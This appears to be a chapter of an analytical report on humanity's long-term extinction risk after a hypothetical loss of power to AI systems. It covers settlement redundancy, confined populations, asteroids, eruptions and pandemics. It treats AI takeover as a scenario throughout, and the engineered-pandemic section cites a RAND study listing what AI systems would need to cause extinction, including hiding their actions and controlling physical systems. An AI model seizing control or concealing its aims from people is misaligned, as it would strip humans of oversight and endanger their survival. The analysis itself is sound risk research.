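| 11 to 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00009 |

Each later period adds a tenth as much hazard as the one before, so the total is 0.011 and the chance of surviving forever is about 99%. After a billion years people would need only 15 settlements. If they stayed at three, their chance of lasting a million years would be about 0.0045%. If they added one settlement per tenfold increase instead of two, they would have a 94% chance of lasting a billion years. They would have no chance of lasting forever, because every period would add the same hazard, 0.009.

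Eubanks gets a similar result from a much worse starting point, using a scheme that adds one copy every year. Even if each copy has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, the chance that at least one copy always remains is 28.9%. Most of the danger comes at the start, when there are only one or two copies. If the scheme gets through its first three years, its chance of lasting forever rises to 88%.

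All of this depends on people being able to rebuild. If they have 15 settlements, each with the same 10% risk per century, but can't replace any that they lose, the last one will fall after about 3,200 years on average. Starting with a thousand settlements would extend the average only to about 7,200 years. People who are not allowed to leave their allotted territory, or who lack the means to settle anywhere new, are in this position and could lose even a large, widely scattered population one place at a time.

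The other essential condition is that settlements fail independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call a very hard problem in practice. Adding settlements doesn't reduce a threat that endangers all of them at once. A shared risk of 1 in 10 million per year would cut the chance of lasting a billion years from 99% to about 4 in 10^44. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in reality. Risks shared by only some settlements do much less damage. In Sandberg and Armstrong's simplest example, a fraction of the settlements always survive or die together, so that group counts as a single settlement. If half of all settlements were linked this way, people could compensate by building about twice as many.

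Floods and local famines affect settlements on Earth fairly independently, but all settlements share an atmosphere and a sun. Colonies on other planets would remove some shared threats, but people without influence could build them only if AI systems allowed it. Even then, the colonies might not be independent. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the system that maintains the copies can itself fail, by not noticing a loss or by restoring a copy badly, and they suggest using several independent systems. If one AI system ran the life support in every human colony, a fault in it could kill everyone, however far apart they lived.

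Refuges are a more modest way to spread out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari's proposal for self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground shelters. They also cite Nick Beckstead's reply that such shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. Disempowerment would probably end human armed forces and their submarines, which would strengthen the case for new shelters. It would also make the shelters harder for people to build.

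### Confined populations

Population biologists have studied how long a population lasts when it can't grow beyond a fixed size. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, models a population that grows at a steady rate, *r*, until it reaches a ceiling, *K*, set by its environment. Catastrophes strike at random with an average frequency of λ per year, and each kills the same fraction, δ, of those alive. The population's long-run growth rate is

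*r* − λε, where ε = −ln(1 − δ).

If this number is positive, the average time to extinction grows as a power of *K*, so a higher ceiling helps a great deal. If it is negative, the average time grows only with the logarithm of *K*, so even an enormous population gains little from its size.

Suppose a catastrophe kills 90% of people once every thousand years on average. The population must then grow by more than 0.23% per year between catastrophes to make up its losses. The next table applies Lande's approximate formulas to one population that grows faster than this and one that grows more slowly.

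| Growth between catastrophes | Average time to extinction, ceiling of 8 million | Average time to extinction, ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per year | 2.8 billion years | 4.5 trillion years |
| 0.1% per year | about 12,000 years | about 17,000 years |

Raising the ceiling a thousandfold makes the first population last about 1,600 times longer, but adds only about 5,000 years to the second. A population with a ceiling of 8,000 people that regrows at 1% per year would last about 1.8 million years on average, roughly a hundred times longer than a population of 8 billion that regrows at 0.1%.

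If AI systems left people alive but confined them, they might control both the population's ceiling and its growth rate. A small reserve would lower the ceiling. Limits on births, or on returning to land after a disaster, would lower the growth rate, which could be worse. Lande also finds that when long-run growth is positive, the average time to extinction hardly depends on the starting population, provided it is large enough to establish itself. A remnant that is free to multiply has almost the same prospects as a full population, so the current number of people is a poor guide to their safety.

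The model also separates catastrophes from ordinary bad luck, such as a run of years with few births. If ordinary bad luck were the only threat to a growing population, its average time to extinction would rise almost exponentially with the ceiling on its size. Such luck is therefore a serious danger to a group of fifty people but a negligible one to a group of millions.

These times are far too optimistic as forecasts for humanity. Every catastrophe in the model spares a fixed share of the population, so a large population can die out only through several catastrophes in close succession. The model leaves out events that kill everyone at once, against which population size would give no protection. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) made a related complaint that general results on population size and persistence rest on a simple treatment of catastrophes. The finding most likely to apply to people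 seems to be the qualitative one that a population must be able to regrow faster than disasters shrink it.

### Could a few survivors recover?

There is a good case that humanity is very hard to kill off completely. Luisa Rodriguez looked at what would happen to the survivors if a catastrophe destroyed the world's food, water, power and government. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, considers three cases and asks whether people would die out within about a generation:

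- If half the population died but buildings and climate were unharmed, extinction would be "exceedingly unlikely".
- If 90% died, with severe damage to infrastructure and the climate, it would be "very unlikely".
- If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people in similar or worse conditions, it would be "fairly unlikely".

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A population needs only about 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to recover, and even a smaller group might survive.

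Most of the optimism comes from the number of separate groups. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance, it would be 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups that large and would put the figure at 90% at most. At 90%, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000.

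The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but Rodriguez acknowledges that some events, such as a nuclear winter, would affect all of them. If there were even a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Still, independence is a more reasonable assumption for scattered bands without aircraft or trade than for people today.

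How much of this would apply to disempowered people depends on what they still have and know. Rodriguez's survivors live at first on stored food and other leftovers, which gives them time to learn how to farm and fish. The world also has between one and two billion subsistence farmers, many of whom already have these skills. If machines supplied all the food for several generations, there might be no such farmers left. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt there, although the Inuit lived well in the same place.

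The survivors in Rodriguez's study can also move into whatever land is still habitable. If the machines kept running after a disaster that killed most people, they might still be using the best land for something else. Rodriguez also leaves out a second catastrophe, whether soon after the first or long afterwards. That is reasonable in a study of the first few decades, but a million years would leave time for many catastrophes, and people would have to recover from every one.

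### Human-made risks that would disappear

If humanity is the greatest danger to itself, losing power might make it safer. People can't start a nuclear war without armies or build a pathogen without laboratories.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* suggest that the gain could be large. They cover existential catastrophe over the next century, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, 2020) and the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Risky Business*). He puts the risk from all natural causes together at only 1 in 10,000 (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years*, 2020).

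Engineered pandemics and nuclear war together pose a risk of about 3.4% per century, some 340 times the natural risk. If all these rates stayed constant, humanity would have about a 3% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for 10,000 years, compared with 99% if it faced only the natural risk.

The inputs are very rough. Ord warns, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that the numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. The estimates also change with events. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since the book came out, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. But the gap between human-made and natural risk is so wide that the point would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

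A more serious problem is that AI systems might take over the world's arsenals and laboratories. They could still use the weapons or lose control of them, and a pathogen that escaped from an automated laboratory would not endanger the machines running it. The risk goes away only if nobody has the weapons or if the AI systems are more careful with them than people were.

The gain also depends on which kind of power people lose. Someone can be shut out of every important decision and still have a well-equipped laboratory at home. To remove the risk of engineered pandemics, AI systems would have to take away people's equipment and skills, or watch people closely enough to stop anyone from misusing them. But people need much of the same equipment and many of the same skills to make vaccines, so the populations safest from engineered pandemics would also be the least able to protect themselves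 from other dangers.

People who stayed in charge might ban the most dangerous research, dismantle their weapons or get much better at stopping outbreaks, so it is also unfair to assume that they would face a 3.4% risk in every future century. Disempowered people would escape the present danger but lose the chance to reduce the remaining risks.

On Ord's figures, disempowerment would lower the total hazard rate if the lost defences and any new dangers added less than about 1 in 2,900 per year. Long-term survival is a much harder standard to meet. A disempowered humanity with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per year would be safer than Ord thinks people are now, but it would still almost certainly die out within 100,000 years.

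## Asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards

For almost all of their history, people could do nothing about asteroids or volcanoes, yet humanity has survived. That long record offers a rare chance to check the argument from cumulative risk.

### How high could the natural rate be?

The background extinction rate is the hazard rate from natural causes alone. Nobody can measure it directly, because humanity has never gone extinct, and adding up the known dangers would miss unknown ones. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used how long humans have already survived to set an upper limit on the rate. This limit covers every natural cause, known or unknown.

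If the extinction rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*ht*), so a high enough rate would have made humanity's survival to date implausibly lucky. Over 200,000 years, a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year leaves a 1 in 10 chance of survival, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 leaves about one chance in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use these two probabilities to set a looser and a stricter standard of proof. The results depend on the starting date chosen for the survival record.

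| Starting point | Years survived | Rate is probably below | Rate is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

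These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower, so they don't settle how likely humans are to survive in the long term. At 1 in 87,000 per year, people would have about a 0.001% chance of lasting another million years, while at 1 in 870,000 they would have a 32% chance.

The last row needs care because *Homo* has included several species, and all but one of them died out. The genus's two million years of survival is good evidence that nothing in that time killed every human species at once, but weaker evidence about how long any one species is likely to last.

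### Were people just lucky?

If science takes a very long time to develop, any species able to study its own past will have survived for a long time, however dangerous its world has been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used four models of how long science might take to develop to test how badly this observer selection bias could distort their upper bounds on extinction risk.

The bias is small in the simplest model, where science has the same probability of arriving every year. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. Very few species would develop science before dying out, and those few would take about 1,000 years on average, so their histories would be much shorter than ours. Even if science arrives extremely slowly, the chance of seeing a record of *t* years rises only from e^(−*ht*) to (1 + *ht*)e^(−*ht*). This moves the looser ceiling from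 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The bias can be severe if science takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If it always takes 195,000 years, a 200,000-year record contains only 5,000 years of evidence, because nobody could have asked the question earlier. The two remaining models, in which science needs several steps or becomes more likely over time, come close to this extreme for some settings. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject those settings because they make it almost impossible for science to develop early. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests that the timing wasn't fixed.

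That argument is only suggestive, because making art is not the same as doing science. Other species provide a better check, because the extinction of some ancient mammal had little effect on whether people would exist to notice it. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is equivalent to 1 in 560,000 per year, and another is 1 in 2.5 million. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate for vertebrates of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. After a correction for gaps in the fossil record, half of all hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted more than about 970,000 years, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1.4 million per year if the rate was constant.

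All of these rates are well below the ceilings for *Homo sapiens*, but two are slightly above the ceiling of 1 in 870,000, which may therefore be a little too low for a typical mammal. People are more numerous and widespread than most mammals and eat a more varied diet, so their rate could well be lower. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year.

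### Which natural events could kill everyone?

The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of dinosaurs, was about 10 km wide. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) finds that experts disagree about whether people would survive a similar impact. Ord thinks they might but considers the risk of extinction high, while others expect some populations to survive. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, Ord considers the risk lower but doesn't rule out extinction.

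Such impacts are extremely rare. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) simulated the orbits of more than 42,000 large asteroids over a billion years, with three versions of each to allow for different rates of drift. They expect 16 to 32 asteroids over 5 km wide to hit the Earth per billion years, including 2 to 4 over 10 km wide. Their rate for asteroids over 5 km wide is a fifth to a tenth of the older estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used.

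Smaller asteroids hit more often. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate from telescope surveys that an asteroid over 1 km wide strikes Earth every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average. The genus *Homo* has therefore probably lived through about three such impacts. If any such impact would have wiped out the genus, its chance of lasting two million years would have been only 3 to 5%.

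Comets are harder to count than asteroids. The 2021 simulation leaves them out. In the 2024 model they make up less than 2% of near-Earth objects, but that model covers only orbits up to about four times as wide as the Earth's, so neither includes comets that fall in from the far reaches of the Solar System.

Very large eruptions are much more common than large impacts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a recent estimate that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once in 17,000 years. An older estimate was once in 1.1 million years. If the recent figure is right, *Homo sapiens* has survived about 18 of these eruptions.

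The largest eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes it unlikely that Toba almost wiped people out, as some researchers used to think. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

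Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are a more serious possibility. They probably played a large part in three of the five biggest mass extinctions. Because they are so slow, the environment would worsen gradually, and people might survive by adapting if they were free to move and change how they lived.

A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy much of the ozone layer. Stranger catastrophes are also possible, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space itself. Nobody would survive that to record it, so the lack of past examples is biased evidence that it is rare. After allowing for that bias, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts the rate of such cosmic catastrophes below about one per billion years.

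| Event | Average interval | Chance of at least one in a million years | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | 570,000–660,000 years | 78–82% | Unlikely |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 30–60 million years | 2–3% | Possibly |
| Asteroid over 10 km | 250–500 million years | 0.2–0.4% | Plausibly |
| Eruption over 1,000 km³ | about 17,000 years | nearly 100% | Very unlikely |
| Flood basalt | 20–30 million years | 3–5% | Possibly |
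| Nearby stellar explosion | 250–500 million years | 0.2–0.4% | Possibly |

If every asteroid over 5 km, every flood basalt and every nearby stellar explosion killed everyone, which is a very pessimistic assumption, the combined extinction risk would be between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 12 million per year. People would then have a 92 to 95% chance of lasting a million years, but less than a 1% chance of lasting 100 million. This rate is at least 13 times lower than the lowest "probably below" ceiling from the survival record, so that record does not rule out additional risk from disease, which the sum omits, or from dangers that nobody has identified.

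### Planetary defence

Asteroids are the only natural hazard on this list that people have begun to prevent, and the first step is finding them. Astronomers knew of about 1,000 near-Earth asteroids at the start of the century and more than 42,000 by September 2026, according to European Space Agency (ESA) figures in Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів* (2026). They have found most of those over 1 km wide, but only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres, which could devastate a region. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for more, was still in development in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

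Asteroids over 1 km across hit Earth about once every 6,000 centuries on average. Astronomers have tracked some 95% of these asteroids, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the remaining chance of an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, about a twentieth of the long-run average. The surveys showed that this century is safer than most, but astronomers can't predict orbits indefinitely. Over a million years, the long-run average applies again unless somebody keeps watching and deflects any asteroid on course to hit Earth.

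Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A telescope in Chile first observed it on 27 December 2024. By late January, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a notification (IAWN, *2024 YR4*, 2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1% (The Asteroid News, *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*). New observations cut it to 0.28% by 20 February (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025) and to a negligible level within days.

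Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact too. Its refined orbit also rules out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years (AAS Nova, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show*, 2026).

The system worked well, but the asteroid 2024 YR4 never threatened humanity as a whole. An impact would have released energy equivalent to 2 to 30 megatons of TNT and caused blast damage up to 80 km away, according to AAS Nova's *An Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025).

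The second step is deflection. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit from 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted.

ESA's Hera spacecraft has now reached the pair to study the effects of the crash. The first results, which the Hera team presented on 25 November 2026, show a stadium-sized crater across the whole width of Dimorphos (IT-Online, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*, 2026). The asteroid is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair. Over the next six months, Hera will measure the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to work out how much momentum the crash transferred and how other asteroids would respond (Military & Aerospace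 Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026). Hera will also release two small satellites in January 2027, one with a radar to look inside the asteroid (ETV Bharat, *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft*, 2026).

DART showed that people can move a small asteroid, Dimorphos, but not that they can move one large enough to kill everyone. A 5 km asteroid has about 36,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and a 10 km one about 290,000 times. If all three were equally dense, the same push would change the larger asteroids' speeds less by those same factors. Deflecting an asteroid that large would take a far more powerful method, decades or centuries of warning, or both.

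Nobody has any comparable way to stop an eruption. People can watch a volcano and move away from it, but the danger to humanity as a whole would come from ash and sulphur that dim sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. The only defences are stored food, cold-tolerant crops and enough surviving communities to start again. Of the three layers of defence, people therefore have only response and resilience to lose.

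### What powerlessness would cost

*Homo sapiens* survived roughly 300,000 years of impacts and eruptions without telescopes, spacecraft or global food reserves. Losing the power to prevent a danger doesn't make the danger common, so the argument's third premise can be true of asteroids and still have little effect on the hazard rate. Even if future spacecraft could deflect every asteroid over 5 km wide, losing them would add no more than about 1 in 31 million to the yearly extinction risk. Over a million years, that would lower the chance of survival by at most about 3 percentage points. A danger with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would add at least 3,000 times as much to the yearly extinction risk.

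The loss hardly matters over the next 100,000 years, but it becomes important over much longer periods. If asteroids over 10 km always cause extinction and smaller ones never do, people with no defence have a 2 to 14% chance of surviving this danger for a billion years, while a perfect defence would remove it. Humanity would therefore need planetary defence to have a good chance of lasting as long as the Earth remains habitable.

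However, the survival record is hard to apply to a disempowered population, because the people who set it were free to move, fed themselves, and for much of the time lived in scattered groups that didn't depend on each other. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a warning from Seth Baum that the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 does not account for how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. An eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might kill people who relied on machines for all their food if it interrupted deliveries for two years.

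Natural hazards would pose an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year if dependence on machines made them about 9 times as deadly, given a background rate of 1 in 87,000, or 87 times as deadly, given a rate of 1 in 870,000. Neither increase is absurd for people who are completely dependent and confined to one place, but both seem far too high for people who keep their land and skills.

### Would AI systems deflect an asteroid?

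A large asteroid impact is partly a shared hazard, one that threatens AI systems as well as people. It could destroy factories, power lines and data centres, and the dust would cut off solar power. AI systems that cared nothing for people might still deflect the asteroid to protect themselves, and save people as a side effect.

This reason weakens as AI systems move their equipment off the Earth, but perhaps only slowly. Suppose a deflection mission costs a thousandth of what all the AI-run equipment on Earth is worth today. If an asteroid were certain to destroy everything on the planet, the mission would still be worth its cost until AI systems had moved more than 99.9% of that equipment elsewhere.

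A search for asteroids has to be paid for before anyone knows whether there is anything to find. The chance of an impact by an asteroid more than 5 km across is at most about 1 in 300,000 per century, so a purely self-interested system would spend no more than that fraction of the value of its property on Earth, per century, to prevent one. Smaller and more frequent impacts would justify some extra spending. But a system that had good backups elsewhere or could rebuild quickly might reasonably decide not to search.

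Machines and people also have different weaknesses. Machines don't need harvests, and those with nuclear power don't need sunlight either. Some asteroid impacts could therefore be large enough to starve everyone but too small to do AI systems lasting harm. Ash from an eruption could damage machines as well as crops, but the two need different protection. AI systems would have their own reasons to clean their solar panels and protect their cooling systems, but no such reason to store grain for people.

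## Pandemics

Disease is the clearest example of a human-only hazard, a danger that threatens people but not AI systems. Unlike volcanic ash, a virus that infects people can't damage a data centre or a power station, so AI systems that cared only about themselves would have no direct reason to stop a pandemic.

AI systems might have an indirect reason to protect people from pandemics for as long as they need workers to build power lines or repair robots. But in a gradual loss of control that need disappears, so this reason would fade at about the time people came to depend on it.

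### Natural pandemics

Natural diseases have killed huge numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone. The influenza of 1918 killed 1 to 5% of the world's population. The epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas were far worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90% of the indigenous population, but there were still survivors across both continents. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes how it could be. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. It seems more plausible that disease would be one of several causes of extinction.

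The record for other species is similar. *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment* (Smith, Sax and Lafferty, 2006) lists disease as a contributing factor in fewer than 4% of the 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500. If disease also made up 4% of humanity's natural extinction risk, and that total risk were at the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 per year, the risk from natural disease would be about 1 in 22 million per year.

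This is only a rough guide. People caused many of the extinctions since 1500 by hunting animals or clearing their habitat, so disease may cause a different share of natural extinctions. Smith and colleagues also warn that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and it is hard to tell whether disease killed off a species that is already gone. Biologists now blame a single fungal disease for the loss of more than 70 amphibian species, over twice as many as the 2006 study could link to all diseases.

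The amphibian fungus is unusual because it can keep infecting a vulnerable species down to the last few animals, since it also survives in water and in frogs that tolerate it. Most diseases spread less easily as their victims become scarce, because the sick meet fewer healthy individuals, and these diseases often die out before the host species does.

### Why some people usually survive

People are spread over every continent, and an outbreak in one place often ends there. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. It found only three clear cases of an epidemic spreading to several societies, all in one region. In a small community, a disease like measles quickly infects almost everyone, runs out of people to infect and disappears.

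Genetic variety also helps populations survive disease. For instance, a mutation fairly common in Europe keeps HIV from entering cells, and a blood-group variant keeps out one kind of malaria parasite. Some researchers think indigenous Amazonians suffered so badly partly because they have less genetic variety. Walker and colleagues couldn't test that directly, but death rates fell so fast over the twentieth century that acquired immunity and better health care must have mattered a great deal.

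Remoteness slows a disease down without reliably stopping it. COVID-19 reached both Antarctic research stations and isolated Amazonian tribes, according to RAND's *The New Bioweapons*. (RAND is an American policy research organisation.)

Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about disease than about asteroids, because for most of that time people lived in small, scattered bands. Large towns are less than 10,000 years old, and by the looser standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, surviving 10,000 years rules out only extinction rates above about 1 in 4,300 per year. Surviving a century of air travel rules out only rates above about 1 in 43 per year. The true rate is surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from biology and medicine.

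Vaccines and hospitals now offset the disease risk from crowding and travel. A disempowered population might still live in crowded conditions but without them. City dwellers lived that way for thousands of years, so it is survivable, but their diseases could spread between continents only as fast as ships could carry them.

### Engineered pandemics

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied whether AI systems could kill everyone if they tried. They started with the hypothesis that no scenario would clearly threaten extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widespread. Vermeer reports in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that the hypothesis held up for nuclear war, but that the team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

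A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species, though Rodriguez was less hopeful about numbers that low. To leave only 8,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill 99.9999% of the world's population, not just of the people it infected.

The team nevertheless concluded that an engineered attack could probably approach 100% lethality and spread rapidly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An attacker would have to find and kill those people too, so Vermeer holds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

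Vermeer lists four things that AI systems would need:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to win human help and hide what they were doing
- the ability to keep going without people

This is reassuring about a world in which people are still in charge. In a permanently disempowered world, AI systems would already control the physical systems and run them without people. They would have little need for human help, or for secrecy, since people couldn't respond. The only missing condition would be the goal of causing extinction. Isolation would also protect communities less than it does from a disease, because machines could search for them.

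Estimates of the overall risk differ enormously. Ord puts existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the coming century, while ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of full extinction to be extremely low. Participants in a forecasting tournament also disagreed. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives their median forecasts of the chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Subject experts put it at 10%, and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions, put it at 4%.

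The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk about 140 times the superforecasters'. If the experts' figure were 1 in 100,000 per year, humanity would have about a 0.005% chance of surviving this danger for a million years, compared with 93% at a rate 140 times lower. Both groups made their forecasts before most of the recent progress in AI, and neither was asked about a world in which people could no longer respond.

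### Who could release a pathogen?

Some human groups might still want to cause a pandemic. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make a weapon from anthrax and carried out nerve-agent attacks. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the cult hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. Such groups are rare, and they could act only if AI systems left them the equipment and failed to detect what they were doing. Rebels against AI rule would have little reason to join them, because a human disease wouldn't harm the AI systems.

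For the same reason, AI systems fighting each other would gain nothing directly from a pathogen. But if one side cared about people or still depended on them, its rivals could threaten people to put pressure on it, so having a protector could be dangerous.

AI systems could cause a pandemic by accident if they keep working with microbes to make fuels, materials or medicines. In a laboratory staffed by humans, the staff would probably be the first to fall ill, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. An automated laboratory has no staff to protect, so its safety rules might be laxer. But it also has no staff to carry an infection home, so it might still leak less often. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

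If Vermeer is right that extinction takes deliberate follow-up, a single accident would probably leave survivors. But even a small chance of killing everyone adds up if accidents keep happening. Suppose a pathogen that kills nearly everyone escapes once every 10,000 years on average, and each escape has a 1% chance of causing extinction. The risk of extinction would be 1 in a million per year, and humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

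### Losing vaccines, surveillance and quarantine

Surveillance means detecting outbreaks early, which requires laboratories and a way to compare cases across regions. Delay matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every week, a response that starts ten weeks late faces about a thousand times as many cases. If AI systems ran the laboratories, people would learn of a new disease only when those systems chose to tell them or when people around them fell ill.

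Vaccines depend even more on outside help. Any inherited stocks would expire within a few years, and after a generation or two, perhaps nobody would still know how to make more.

Quarantine is the easiest defence to keep, provided a community gets advance warning and has enough food. Disempowerment could make quarantine easier. If machines grew and delivered all the food, few people would need to travel for work, and deliveries could continue without human drivers who might spread infection. Quarantine would be harder if AI systems housed everyone close together or moved people around without regard to disease.

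Very good protection from infection would create a new risk by leaving people without immunity. Walker and colleagues explain that small Amazonian societies can go so long between epidemics that everyone with immunity dies before the disease returns, so it strikes almost as if it were new. AI systems that kept people free of infection for centuries could cause the same lack of immunity worldwide. People would be healthier than ever while the protection lasted, but if it lapsed even briefly, diseases that are now mild might kill a large share of them.

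### Peoples living in isolation today

Some people already live with this kind of danger. Survival International, which campaigns for uncontacted peoples, counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that avoid contact with outsiders, 124 of them in Brazil (*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). Official figures are more conservative. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has 114 records of isolated peoples in the Amazon but has confirmed only 29, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*.

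Isolated peoples have little immunity to diseases that are common elsewhere. They can hide, leave warning signs or shoot arrows at intruders, but their exposure depends largely on where other people decide to log, mine, preach or build roads. Measles killed an entire Yanomami community in Brazil between 1967 and 1975, when a highway went through its land. Survival International warns that almost half of all isolated groups could disappear within ten years if outsiders don't change their behavior.

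In 1981 Sydney Possuelo, a Funai official, led an expedition to contact the Arara people. He was determined that nobody would die and brought doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, but diseases arrived anyway and people died. Brazil later adopted a policy of avoiding contact.

Survival International concludes that medical care has done little to reduce the harm, but Walker and colleagues disagree. In their records, the share of people who died in each epidemic ranged from under 1% to 97% and averaged 25%, but it fell over time, and every recorded epidemic since 2000 killed less than 5%. There were only four of these, however, and two were hepatitis, which rarely kills a large share of people. Kim Hill, a co-author who was present soon after several first contacts, argues that outsiders can cut deaths almost to zero if they provide treatment around the clock and stay for years.

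| Community | Care from outsiders | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ache band, Paraguay, 1978 | Antibiotics, and food for the sick | 1 of 25 people |
| Puerto Barra Ache, Paraguay, from 1979 | Continuous care from a missionary family | 0 of 35 people |
| Yora, Peru | Good care for up to six months, until the missionaries went on leave | Dozens within a few weeks |
| Another Ache community, 1975 | Care for a year, until the missionaries took a holiday | Many |

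Four cases can't settle the medical dispute, but the last two show how dangerous dependence can be. Nobody meant the Yora any harm, but they died because their carers left and they had no way to find new ones.

Outsiders also decide which policy these peoples live under, and the peoples themselves take no part in the debate. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to track eight isolated groups and found that only one was large and growing. The other seven probably had fewer than 120 members each. The researchers recommend well-organised contact with groups that aren't growing, because those groups may die out if left alone. Survival International, which also wants the groups to survive, answers that they have chosen isolation and have a right to it.

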